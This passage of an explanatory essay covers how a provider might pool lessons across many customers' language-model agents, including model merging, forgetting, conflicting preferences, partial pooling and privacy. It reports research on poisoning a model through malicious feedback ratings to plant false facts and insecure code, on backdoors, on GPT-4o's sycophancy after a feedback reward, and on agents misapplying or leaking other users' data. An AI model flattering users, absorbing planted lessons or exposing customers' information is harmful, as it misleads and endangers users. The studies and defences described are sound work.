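The smaller merged model has 81% of the specialists' accuracy, but this overstates what the merge preserved, because the original network already scored about 48%. The specialists had gained 42 points through training, and merging them with TIES kept about 60% of that gain. A single model trained on all the data achieved about 96% of it. One set of weights could therefore hold nearly all eight skills, and most of the loss came from the merging method.

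Merging works better with larger and more capable base models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues merged up to eight specialist language models, each with 1 billion to 64 billion weights. Larger models lost less performance when merged, and the choice of merging method mattered less. Merging eight large specialists often produced a model that did better on unfamiliar tasks than one trained on all the specialists' data.

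Tests from 2025 gave less encouraging results on familiar tasks. *MergeBench*, by He, Zeng and colleagues, merged models of 2 to 9 billion weights that specialized in mathematics, coding, instruction following, safety and languages other than English. Stronger base models again merged better, but the merged models still trailed jointly trained models on the specialists' own tasks. *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, by Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, tried six methods on four base models, with twelve specialists for each. Only the simple scaled sum of task vectors reliably produced gains. Newer methods meant to reduce interference usually made the models substantially worse, so TIES's success with image classifiers is a poor guide to how well it would work on a fleet of language models.

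Merging can still be useful as one step in training. Cohere's 2025 report on its Command A model describes training specialist models in areas such as code and safety, merging their weights, and training the merged model further. The later training can repair some of the damage from merging, but it needs suitable data, which a provider might not have if its customers keep their records private.

### Preventing one lesson from weakening another

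Gathering all the records doesn't solve the problem of order. A provider that updates its model every five hours trains on today's work after last month's, so today's lessons can overwrite older ones. For a small training step, the effect of lesson A on the error L_B for lesson B is approximately

change in L_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B),

where η is the size of the step and g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two lessons. If the gradients point in broadly similar directions, learning A also improves B. If they are at right angles, A has almost no effect on B. If they point in opposing directions, learning A makes B worse.

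Replay reduces the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, so each update reflects both. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, took models already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens and trained them further on new text. Replaying 5% old text was enough when the new text was also in English, and 25% when it was in German. With suitable learning rates, the updated models did about as well as models trained from scratch on all the old and new text. SOP used much more replay, drawing between 20% and 80% of each task's examples from older human demonstrations, but it leaves open how a robot could keep acquiring new skills without forgetting.

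Another approach is to change fewer weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a model with a large internal memory in which each token uses only a few slots. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. Its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, although the model learned no more of the new facts with either method. A LoRA adapter can be removed, but the model may have forgotten a good deal while the adapter is in use.

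On-policy training seems to cause less forgetting because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with training on supplied answers. When both models had learned a new task equally well, the one trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of its older abilities. The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. This gives some reason to expect Cursor's live updates to cause relatively little forgetting, but Cursor hasn't published measurements of what Composer forgets.

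Distillation can make a correction more precise. Cursor gives the example of Composer trying to use a tool that doesn't exist. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one such error barely affects the final reward. During training, Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake, which changes the probabilities of the next words. It then trains Composer to produce the changed probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. A provider could use the same method to move a shared note, such as the date format, into the weights without retraining on whole conversations.

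A model can also learn from an earlier version of itself. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained the openly available model Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents and measured how well it still followed instructions.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
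| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% ordinary chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

The ordinary chat acted as a form of replay and prevented most of the damage, but the model gained less new knowledge. In the last step, the model wrote its own replies to ordinary requests and was trained to match the original model's probabilities. This restored most of the lost ability without erasing what the model had learned about the company. But the experiment added only one company's documents. A fleet would have to absorb lessons from thousands of customers, one update after another, and small losses from each update could add up.

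### A direct test

One could test pooling directly by training several versions of one model on the same records, such as 2,000 refund records from each of fifty retailers. For a fair comparison, every version would start from the same weights and use an adapter of the same size.

| Version | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty local models | Each retailer's own 2,000 records | The standard that pooling has to beat |
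| One small pooled model | 2,000 records drawn from all fifty retailers | To separate variety from quantity |
| One large pooled model | All 100,000 records | To measure the full gain from pooling |
| One merge | The fifty local weight changes, combined once | To measure the loss from merging at the end |
| Repeated merges | Local training with a merge after every few steps | To find out whether frequent merging recovers it |

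The researchers could plant lessons in a known number of retailers' records. For example, they might add one fault to the payment tool that appears in all fifty retailers' records, and a different fault that appears in only one retailer's. They would then test every version on new refunds with each fault, and on older abilities unrelated to refunds. Repeating the experiment with 5 and 500 retailers would show whether the rare lessons fade as the number of retailers grows.

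The results would strongly support central pooling if the large pooled model beat the local models on the common fault, matched them on the rare one, and kept its older abilities. If it learned the common fault but missed the rare one, and a larger adapter didn't help, the results would favor local adaptation for rare lessons. If joint training succeeded and both kinds of merging failed, a provider would need the customers' records, and retraining on them every few months might be enough. The planted lessons must not contradict one another, because no amount of capacity would let a model satisfy two lessons that require different answers to the same input.

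## What happens when customers' experiences contradict each other?

Suppose one shop accepts returns for 14 days and another for 30. A model can learn both rules if its input shows which shop it is serving. If training on the second rule then makes the model worse at applying the first, the problem is interference, and training on both rules together or using a larger model may solve it. Experiences conflict only when the input doesn't show what distinguishes the cases. For example, a shopper might ask, in a chat that doesn't name the shop, whether she can return her boots after three weeks. The model gets the same input in both cases, but the right answer is no at the first shop and yes at the second.

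If 60% of such questions come from shops with the 14-day rule, a model that always answers no is right 60% of the time, and no model can do better, however many weights or records it has. Ordinary training may do worse, because it teaches the model to answer no with probability 0.6. A model that picks its answers at that rate is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

A provider can often remove a conflict by adding a line to the context. For example, one retailer's old payment tool needs dates like 07/10/2026, so its records conflict with the others' if the model sees both tools only as "refund". Including the version number in the tool's description removes that conflict. The two laboratories' slides conflict if the model sees only the image, and adding the staining time might be enough to distinguish them.

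To check for such a conflict, the provider could retrain the pooled model with the customer's name in every record. If the contradictory errors disappear, the missing information was the customer's identity. If they remain, the cause may be interference or too few examples. Names help only with customers who appear in the training records, whereas a description such as "accepts returns for 30 days" also works for new customers.

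### Hidden context in people's preferences

Often nobody knows which fact is missing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the learning program's data. This can include who gave the feedback, on what day, and by which standard.

They analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. People see two replies and choose one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. In the usual reward model, the probability that someone prefers reply a to reply b is

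P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r(a) and r(b) are the two scores. Each reply has a single score, whoever is judging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model, and equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, the scores rank the replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it.

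The reply with the highest Borda count may not have the highest average benefit. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The table adds made-up numbers for the benefits to this example.

| Students | Share of users | Benefit if the reply mentions the grant | Benefit if it doesn't |
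|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Low income | 20% | 20 | 5 |
| Average over all students | | 7.2 | 5 |

The high-income students slightly prefer a reply about something else, so that reply wins 80% of the comparisons. It scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher, and the chatbot learns to leave out the grant for everyone. The average student loses 2.2 points of benefit as a result.

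Better statistics can't fix this, because a comparison records which reply someone preferred but not by how much. Suppose low-income students gained only 6 from hearing about the grant. The average benefit of mentioning it would be 4.4, so leaving it out would be better, yet every student would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings agree under some conditions, for example when people's opinions vary independently and in the same way around each reply's average. That condition fails here because students differ much more about the grant than about the alternative. Maximising average benefit isn't always right either, since a few people with extreme preferences could then outweigh everyone else.

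Pooled preferences can also go against the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose fifty retailers judge three replies to a shopper with a late return. Thirty rank a full refund first, store credit second and a discount code third. The other twenty rank store credit first, the discount code second and a full refund third. A full refund beats each alternative by 30 to 20. But Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so store credit gets 70 points, a full refund 60 and the discount code 20, and the pooled model would offer store credit.

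If the retailers had never considered the discount code, the full refund would have won. The thirty retailers who prefer the full refund could also make it win by falsely ranking store credit last, which would give the full refund 60 points, the discount code 50 and store credit 40. A provider that shows the reward model and the chatbot each retailer's policy doesn't need to choose one option for all of them.

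Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both, without data on which standard each judge had used. The models then scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%.

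To detect such disagreements, they trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that judges applied different standards. In the better version, ranking replies by the low end of the range cut the rate at which the model preferred harmful replies from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A provider could use this method to look for conflicts in its fleet's feedback, but a wide range wouldn't show which customer needs which reply. The experiment also tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

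The Borda result concerns comparisons, but direct rewards can cause similar trouble. Cursor's simplified reward for its Tab model was 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one. Suppose 30% of requests come from firms that always accept a certain style of comment, and 70% from firms that always reject it. If the model's input doesn't distinguish the firms, showing the suggestion every time gives an average reward of 0.05 per request, which is better than showing nothing, even though 70% of the suggestions are rejected. If the input did distinguish them, the model could show the suggestion only to programmers who would accept it, and the average reward would rise to 0.225.

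### Pooled approval in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

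The episode shows that a model can do well on pooled approval while getting worse in a way that approval doesn't measure, and that the worse model can reach a very large number of users within days. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It also doesn't test the Borda result, because users who give a thumbs-up aren't choosing between two replies.

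In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, so the sycophancy didn't necessarily come from disagreement between users. The same person may enjoy flattery today and next month regret the decision it encouraged. A private model trained on her ratings could learn to flatter her too, and OpenAI found that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Adapting the model to each user therefore wouldn't solve a problem caused by the feedback itself.

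### How much weight to give other customers' evidence

A model may know which customer it serves but have seen too little of that customer's work to learn from it alone. Suppose each retailer's agent predicts how long replacement parts take to arrive from overseas. Retailers use different couriers, so their true average delivery times differ, with a standard deviation of two days (variance τ² = 4). Individual deliveries vary around each retailer's own average with a standard deviation of ten days (variance σ² = 100). Each retailer has records of n deliveries.

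A local estimate, the average of the retailer's own deliveries, has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A fully pooled estimate is the average over all retailers. With many retailers, the noise in this average nearly vanishes, but each retailer's true value still differs from it, so the error is about τ². Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = k × (local average) + (1 − k) × (common average).

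Its expected squared error is k²σ²/n + (1 − k)²τ². This is smallest when

k = n / (n + σ²/τ²) = n / (n + 25),

and the error is then 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²).

| Deliveries per retailer | Weight on the local average | Local error | Pooled error | Partially pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 100 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 17% | 20 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 80% | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.1 | 4 | 0.098 |

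Local and pooled estimates are equally accurate when a retailer has 25 deliveries. The pooled estimate is better with fewer deliveries, and the retailer's own is better with more. Partial pooling beats both at any number of deliveries, but it helps most near 25, where it halves the error. Small customers gain much more than large ones. A retailer with 1,000 deliveries reduces its error by only about 2%, so it has little reason to share its records to improve its own predictions.

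Partial pooling works this well only if the provider knows how much customers differ, and it can't learn that from one customer. If it believed τ² was 1, then at n = 100 it would give the local average a weight of 50% instead of 80%, and the error would be 1.25, which is worse than local learning.

The errors in the table are also averages over customers, so pooling can increase the error for an unusual customer while reducing it for most. Suppose a retailer has five deliveries on record, and its parts really take six days longer than the common average. Its local error is still 20, but its partially pooled error is 25.6 and its fully pooled error is 36. A provider that reports only the average improvement would miss this increase.

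The same method works for whole models. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, study a system that trains a shared model w_g and a local model wᵢ for each customer i at the same time. With m equally important customers, it minimises the average over customers of

Lᵢ(wᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖wᵢ − w_g‖²,

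where Lᵢ is the error on customer i's records. The second part penalises local models for moving away from the shared one. With λ = 0, every customer learns alone, and as λ grows, the local models move towards the shared one. In the delivery example, if Lᵢ is half the mean squared error, λ = 25/n gives exactly the best weight k.

Yu and colleagues show that purely local training has an error of order 1/n. With very strong coupling, the error is of order 1/(mn) + R², where R² limits how far each customer's best model can lie from the average of those models. Using everyone's data reduces the 1/n term to 1/(mn), but treating different customers alike adds the R² term. Stronger coupling also requires customers' machines to communicate more often.

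### Why choosing one extreme isn't enough

An earlier result seems to make partial pooling unnecessary. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares federated averaging with purely local training. It proves that at any given level of difference between customers, measured by R², at least one of the two is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can have a lower worst-case error, except by a constant factor. Federated averaging is optimal when R² is below a threshold of order 1/n, and local training is optimal above it. In the delivery example, this corresponds to comparing τ² with σ²/n.

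The proof assumes that customers have similar amounts of data and that the loss is bounded, smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A language model's loss isn't convex, and some of a provider's customers may have thousands of times as many records as others, so the theorem is at most a rough guide for a real fleet.

Even where its conditions hold, it doesn't make partial pooling useless. In the delivery example, a retailer that always picks the better extreme has an error of either σ²/n or τ², whichever is smaller. Compared with the best partial pooling, that error is larger by a factor of

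1 + (smaller error) / (larger error),

which is never more than 2. Because the theorem ignores constant factors, it treats an error of 4 and an error of 2 as equally good. A retailer with 25 deliveries would care about the difference, since it would need another 25 to halve its error by itself. Chen and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that either extreme is enough in practice.

Their journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), calls the result an approximate alternative and adds a compromise. Customers can first train a shared model and then fine-tune it on their own records, which is also minimax optimal if they stop fine-tuning at the right point. In a simulation with five customers and 100 examples each, the fine-tuned models were roughly as accurate as the better of the shared and local models as the customers became more different.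 A provider can also train both a shared model and local ones, test them on held-out records, and use whichever does better, without estimating R first.

The theorem also assumes that all customers' best models lie around one centre, but they may form groups. Suppose half the retailers ship parts by air, with an average delivery time of 20 days, and half by sea, with an average of 60, while the variance within each group is still 4. The variance across all retailers is now 404, so the theorem's rule favours local training, which has an error of 20 at n = 5. Partial pooling towards the overall average of 40 days only reduces the error to 19. But if the provider separates the two groups and partially pools within each, the error falls to 3.3. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to show that their rule can fail across all customers but still hold within each group.

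### Mixed designs for language models

A provider of language models can combine shared and local lessons in at least three ways. It can train a shared base and give each customer a small adapter. It can group similar customers, such as laboratories with the same staining time, and train one model or adapter per group. Or it can keep several sets of lessons and choose among them for each request, which engineers call routing. Before doing any of this, it should check whether one shared adapter is enough.

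*PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes a system for aligning a language model with different groups' values in three languages. The team compared a separate adapter for each language with one adapter trained on all three.

| Adapter | Chinese | Indonesian | Sinhala | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per language | 78.8% | 68.7% | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| One shared | 78.5% | 71.5% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

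The shared model could use the language of the question to identify the group, so differences between the groups' values didn't have to cause conflict. Sharing helped considerably in two languages and did almost no harm in the third.

*FedALT* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from merging separately trained adapters. Eight simulated customers each worked on a different language task. Federated averaging beat local training on detecting paraphrases and working out what a pronoun refers to, but did worse on commonsense reasoning and text classification. These losses are better evidence of interference than of conflict, because the customers had different tasks and the input was usually enough to identify the task.

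To keep the gains without the losses, Bian and colleagues give each customer k two adapters. The local one learns only from that customer's work. The other is made from the average of all the other customers' local adapters, and it stays fixed while customer k trains. For an input x, a layer of the model computes

y = Wx + α_k(x) B_k A_k x + (1 − α_k(x)) B_rest A_rest x.

Here W is the unchanged base, B_k A_k is the customer's own adapter and B_rest A_rest is the average of everyone else's. The customer also trains a small network that sets α_k(x) between 0 and 1 for each input. A retailer could then rely on the shared average for the date format and on its own adapter for the returns policy. Bian and colleagues report better results than earlier mixed methods. But the average is useful only if the other customers broadly agree. If half of them use one payment tool and half use another, their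 average may suit nobody. Keeping every other customer's adapter separate would avoid this, but the storage and traffic for each customer would grow with the number of customers.

*FedLAFP* (2026) reviews several other ways researchers have divided adapters. For example, customers can share one of the two matrices in the product BA and keep the other private. FedLAFP itself uses an ordinary low-rank adapter for the shared lessons and a different kind for the private ones, which can make full-rank changes.

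A local adapter may add little on top of a good shared one. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), researchers first trained a shared adapter for each of seven tasks, then a local one on each user's history. The local adapters raised accuracy from 36.1% to 48.8% at tagging films but only from 80.5% to 81.1% at sorting news into categories, and they slightly lowered the scores for paraphrasing tweets and writing titles for academic papers.

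To check that the film result came from each user's own habits, the researchers also trained each user's adapter on somebody else's history. That added 1.2 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for the user's own history, so most of the gain did depend on the user's own habits. The 12.7-point average counts every request equally. When the researchers counted every user equally instead, the average gain was 3.0 points, so users with many requests must have gained much more than the others. If those users also had longer histories, the delivery calculation would predict their larger gains.

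Users may not each need a full private adapter, because much of what looks like personal adaptation follows patterns that many users share. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared adapters trained separately for different users. They found 32 directions of change, 0.8% of the possible number, that accounted for 54.1% to 67.9% of the weight changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions.

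Their system, LINEUP, first trains a common bank of small weight changes on many users' records. For a new user, it selects suitable changes from the bank based on her history, then adjusts the mix for each request. Finally, it fits eight numbers to her history to correct what the mix gets wrong. The private adapters in their comparison had 4.19 million numbers each. A million users would therefore need 4.19 trillion numbers with private adapters, but 8 million with LINEUP, plus the shared bank. The team tested six tasks, including tagging films and predicting ratings. LINEUP scored better than eight alternatives, including private adapters, on all 12 measures. On predicted ratings, its typical error was 11.4% lower than that of the best alternative.

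The test tasks are mostly short ones in which many people have similar tastes. Eight numbers may be enough to describe a user in terms of known patterns, but they are unlikely to encode a company's returns policy or a new laboratory procedure. The test is therefore better evidence for using them to make small personal corrections to shared habits than for using them to replace a firm's own adapter.

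Sui and colleagues also show why routing by customer isn't enough. On two tasks, they measured how much each of eight shared directions helped with different requests. Differences between requests from the same user accounted for 82.7% of the variation on one task and 61.3% on the other, after they adjusted for the overall size of the effects. A retailer's questions about refunds may need a different set of shared lessons than its questions about lost parcels.

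Programs outside the weights can use the same approach, as EvolveNet does when it limits a shared change to the kind of work it came from. A written skill can also include limits, for example by giving one date format for the old payment tool and another for the new one.

Routing can resolve a conflict only if the router has information that distinguishes the cases. A customer's history often provides it. If the agent's last five refunds went through with dates written like 07/10/2026, the retailer probably uses the old tool, even if nobody recorded its version. A new customer has no such history, so the agent has to ask or start with the common answer. To group customers or build a shared bank of changes, the provider needs records or weight changes from many firms, including some that compete with each other.

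## Can one customer's experience harm or expose another?

A provider that pools records from competing firms may spread errors and private information along with useful lessons. One retailer's note can correct the date format at forty-nine others, but a false note can break their refunds just as quickly, and a careless one can show them a shopper's address. A false note may come from someone who wants to do harm, or from an honest user whose rule is right only for her own employer.

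### False lessons planted through feedback

Providers often train later models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one malicious user could do harm through these ratings even when many honest users also rate replies. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies, mixed her ratings with ordinary ones, and trained a model on the result. She tried to teach the model about an animal that doesn't exist, feed it false financial news, and get it to write code that skips a security check.

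Most of the experiments used 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. Afterwards, when choosing between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. When choosing between two pieces of code, the model chose the insecure one 53% of the time, which is close to chance, but it also wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to open-ended requests. Its score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a provider that relied on such tests wouldn't have noticed these changes.

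Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the effect of the malicious ones. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share. They suggest that the gradients from ordinary ratings are nearly at right angles to the false lesson, so training on them doesn't undo it. The same property would help a provider preserve a true lesson that only one retailer had taught, since it doesn't depend on whether the lesson is true.

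The attack was much weaker on open-ended factual questions. With up to 5,000 total ratings, the model answered questions about the animal and the news as before. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. A second training method also had a much smaller effect, about 11% on two-way choices. The experiments used open-weight models with about 7 billion weights and did not test a live product, where companies may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't see. The results make it plausible that one user could teach a small model a bad coding habit, but they are weaker evidence that a user could teach it a made-up fact.

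She would also need the provider to count hundreds of her ratings. If it counted at most five from each account, she would need 20 accounts to get 100 malicious ratings counted. This limit would deter a casual attacker more than one who can open accounts cheaply.

A provider can also limit an attacker's influence by having several models vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every token. One corrupted example can spoil only the model trained on its part, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. If these have V₁ and V₂ votes, an attacker who corrupts k examples can't change the winner as long as

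V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

With fifty models and a vote of 40 to 10, the result would survive 14 corrupted examples. But a user with 100 ratings could affect all fifty models if her ratings were scattered among the parts of the data used to train them. The provider would have to put all of each user's data in the same part, so that the result would survive corrupted data from 14 users, however many ratings each had given.

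In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, splitting and voting cut the success rate of practical attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that all the models have to run for every token. Voting also removes valid lessons that few customers have learned. If only one retailer has encountered a particular fault in the payment tool, its model will lose the vote 49 to 1.

SkillClaw and FedSkillGit test each new shared note before publishing it, which should stop notes that make copies fail their tasks. But a note that recommends insecure code could pass this test, because the code may still work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel raises the same problem for weights, asking how a provider that merges lessons between users could stop a user from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. He says he knows of little research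 on keeping a model well behaved while its weights constantly change.

### Valid rules applied to the wrong customer

A lesson can do harm without an attacker. Suppose a hospital employee asks an agent how many patients there were last year and explains that she means the past twelve months. The agent saves her definition. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies her definition and gives him the wrong number, which he has no reason to suspect.

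Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured this kind of error with agents that used GPT-4o. In two sets of tests, an agent queried hospital databases, and in a third, an agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace. The team wrote 34 harmless conventions, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, and had one user introduce each. Other users then gave the agent related tasks that it could do correctly without the convention in its memory.

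| Shared memory | Later tasks that went wrong | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These figures show that an agent with a misleading rule in its memory will often apply it to the wrong person. They don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues picked conventions and tasks that were likely to clash. In the eICU tests without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that the agent presented as correct. In the rest, it gave no answer, which a user would at least notice.

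In the cleaning step, a model rewrote each record before storage to remove anything that applied only to the original user. If it couldn't separate that from the useful content, it stored nothing. This worked well in Slack, where the memory was all conversation. The hospital agent's memory also held program code, which the cleaning didn't fully cover. The model could delete the sentence about rounding but leave the rounding command in the code, and the agent then copied that command for the next user. A provider that shares programs as well as notes would therefore have to clean both.

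*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that weren't designed to cause trouble. In one version of the system, agents could see other users' preferences, labeled by user, and were told not to apply them. Among failed tasks in which an agent had seen such preferences, about 3.4% involved the agent wrongly using another user's value. The rate ranged from 0.3% to 10.7%, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures include only cases that a language model judge confirmed three times out of three. Counting cases it confirmed at least twice would raise the average to 4.0% on service tasks, such as deliveries and travel, and 5.5% on coding. Labels and instructions evidently reduce the risk but don't remove it.

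Their preferred system, ShareMem, shares procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. In the refund example, the shared note would include the step of looking up which date format the shop's payment tool accepts, and the agent would get the format itself from the retailer's own memory. ShareMem scored higher than sharing everything on the main measure in all eight comparisons. It also scored 0.2 to 4.1 points higher than agents that had only their own user's memory, across three benchmarks and four models.

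Those gains depended on the quality of the shared lessons. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including failed ones, on a test of website navigation, ShareMem's lead over private memory fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. A fleet that learns mostly from its own work would have to filter its records carefully, though filtering also removes some useful ones.

An agent can write a rule too broadly from the start, before anyone shares it. In one test in *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, an agent learned court administration from example cases. Several cases involved no fees of a certain kind, so the agent wrote a rule never to charge them. Accuracy on new cases was 48% without learned rules and between 40% and 46% with them, depending on how the agent had learned. The set of rules that did worst on new cases scored 74% on the cases it came from.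 A provider that tested a lesson only on the customer it came from could easily share a rule that fails for other customers.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes that saving something to a shared store should never silently widen the group it applies to. The store must therefore be able to record narrow limits. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests a memory with four levels: everyone, one user, one agent, and one user's dealings with one agent. If a user asks one agent to keep a project's codename to itself, only the last level is narrow enough, because all of that user's agents can read the user-level memory.

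### Private details in shared notes

A customer may also find another customer's private details in the shared store, most simply when a search returns the wrong person's notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments called MemLeak, in which agents searched a pooled store and received entries belonging to other simulated users. Giving each user a separate store prevented this, as did filtering the entries by owner or checking who owned the results before the agent saw them.

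An attacker may also try to extract the records. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) found that agents could be vulnerable to such attempts. The agents it studied stored all users' records together, and it recommends separating the records by user and by session.

The model can't be relied on to keep one customer's information from another. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents serving several users could tell which information a task required and who was allowed to see it. Better system design helped, but even leading models failed to restrict information reliably to authorised users. Ordinary software around the model should therefore enforce these limits, as it does in other databases. This works for notes because each has an owner the software can check, but not for lessons stored in the model's weights.

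### Memorisation and differential privacy

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and can repeat them word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. A model trained on refunds the fleet has handled could likewise give a shopper at one retailer the address of a shopper at another.

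Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Let D be the records of all customers and D′ the same records without one customer's. Training involves chance, so the same records can produce different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

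and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, including or removing one customer can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small extra probability δ. With a small ε, someone who examines the finished model can learn almost nothing about whether that customer's records were in the training data.

This guarantee also limits what the model can learn from one customer. Suppose only one retailer has encountered a certain fault in the payment tool, and training without its records has a 1% chance of producing a model that avoids the fault. If ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, including the records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. A better training method can't raise this limit, because it follows from the definition of the guarantee. An ε of 8 would raise the limit to an almost 3,000-fold increase, so the model could learn to avoid the fault, but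 the guarantee would then give the retailer little protection.

Lessons that several customers share are easier to learn. Under ε-differential privacy, including one customer's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. For m customers, that limit grows to e^(mε). With ε = 1 and five customers, it is about 148, so differential privacy no longer prevents a 1% chance from becoming a near certainty.

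The usual way to train with this guarantee shows the same effect. The provider shrinks each customer's weight change Δᵢ, if necessary, so that its length is at most C. It then adds random noise to the sum before averaging:

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N + σCz) / N.

Here N is the number of customers, z is a list of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the amount of noise. If m customers' changes all point in the direction of one lesson, they add up to at most mC in that direction, where the noise is typically about σC. With σ = 5, a lesson from one retailer is a fifth as large as the noise, and a lesson from fifty is ten times as large. Repeating the update over many rounds makes the lesson stand out more from the noise, but each round also raises the total ε.

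Differential privacy is therefore best suited to the lessons that central pooling handles best, such as the date format. The retailer with the unusual fault can keep what it learned about the fault in its own notes or adapter, which the shared model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Differential privacy also limits how much a malicious customer can change the shared model.

If D′ leaves out one shopper instead of one retailer, the guarantee protects that shopper's address, but the model can still learn from a fault that affected 2,000 different shoppers at the same shop. This may be a reasonable compromise when the concern is personal data, but it wouldn't satisfy a retailer that wants to hide its methods from competitors, because those methods appear in thousands of shoppers' records.

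### When keeping the records local helps

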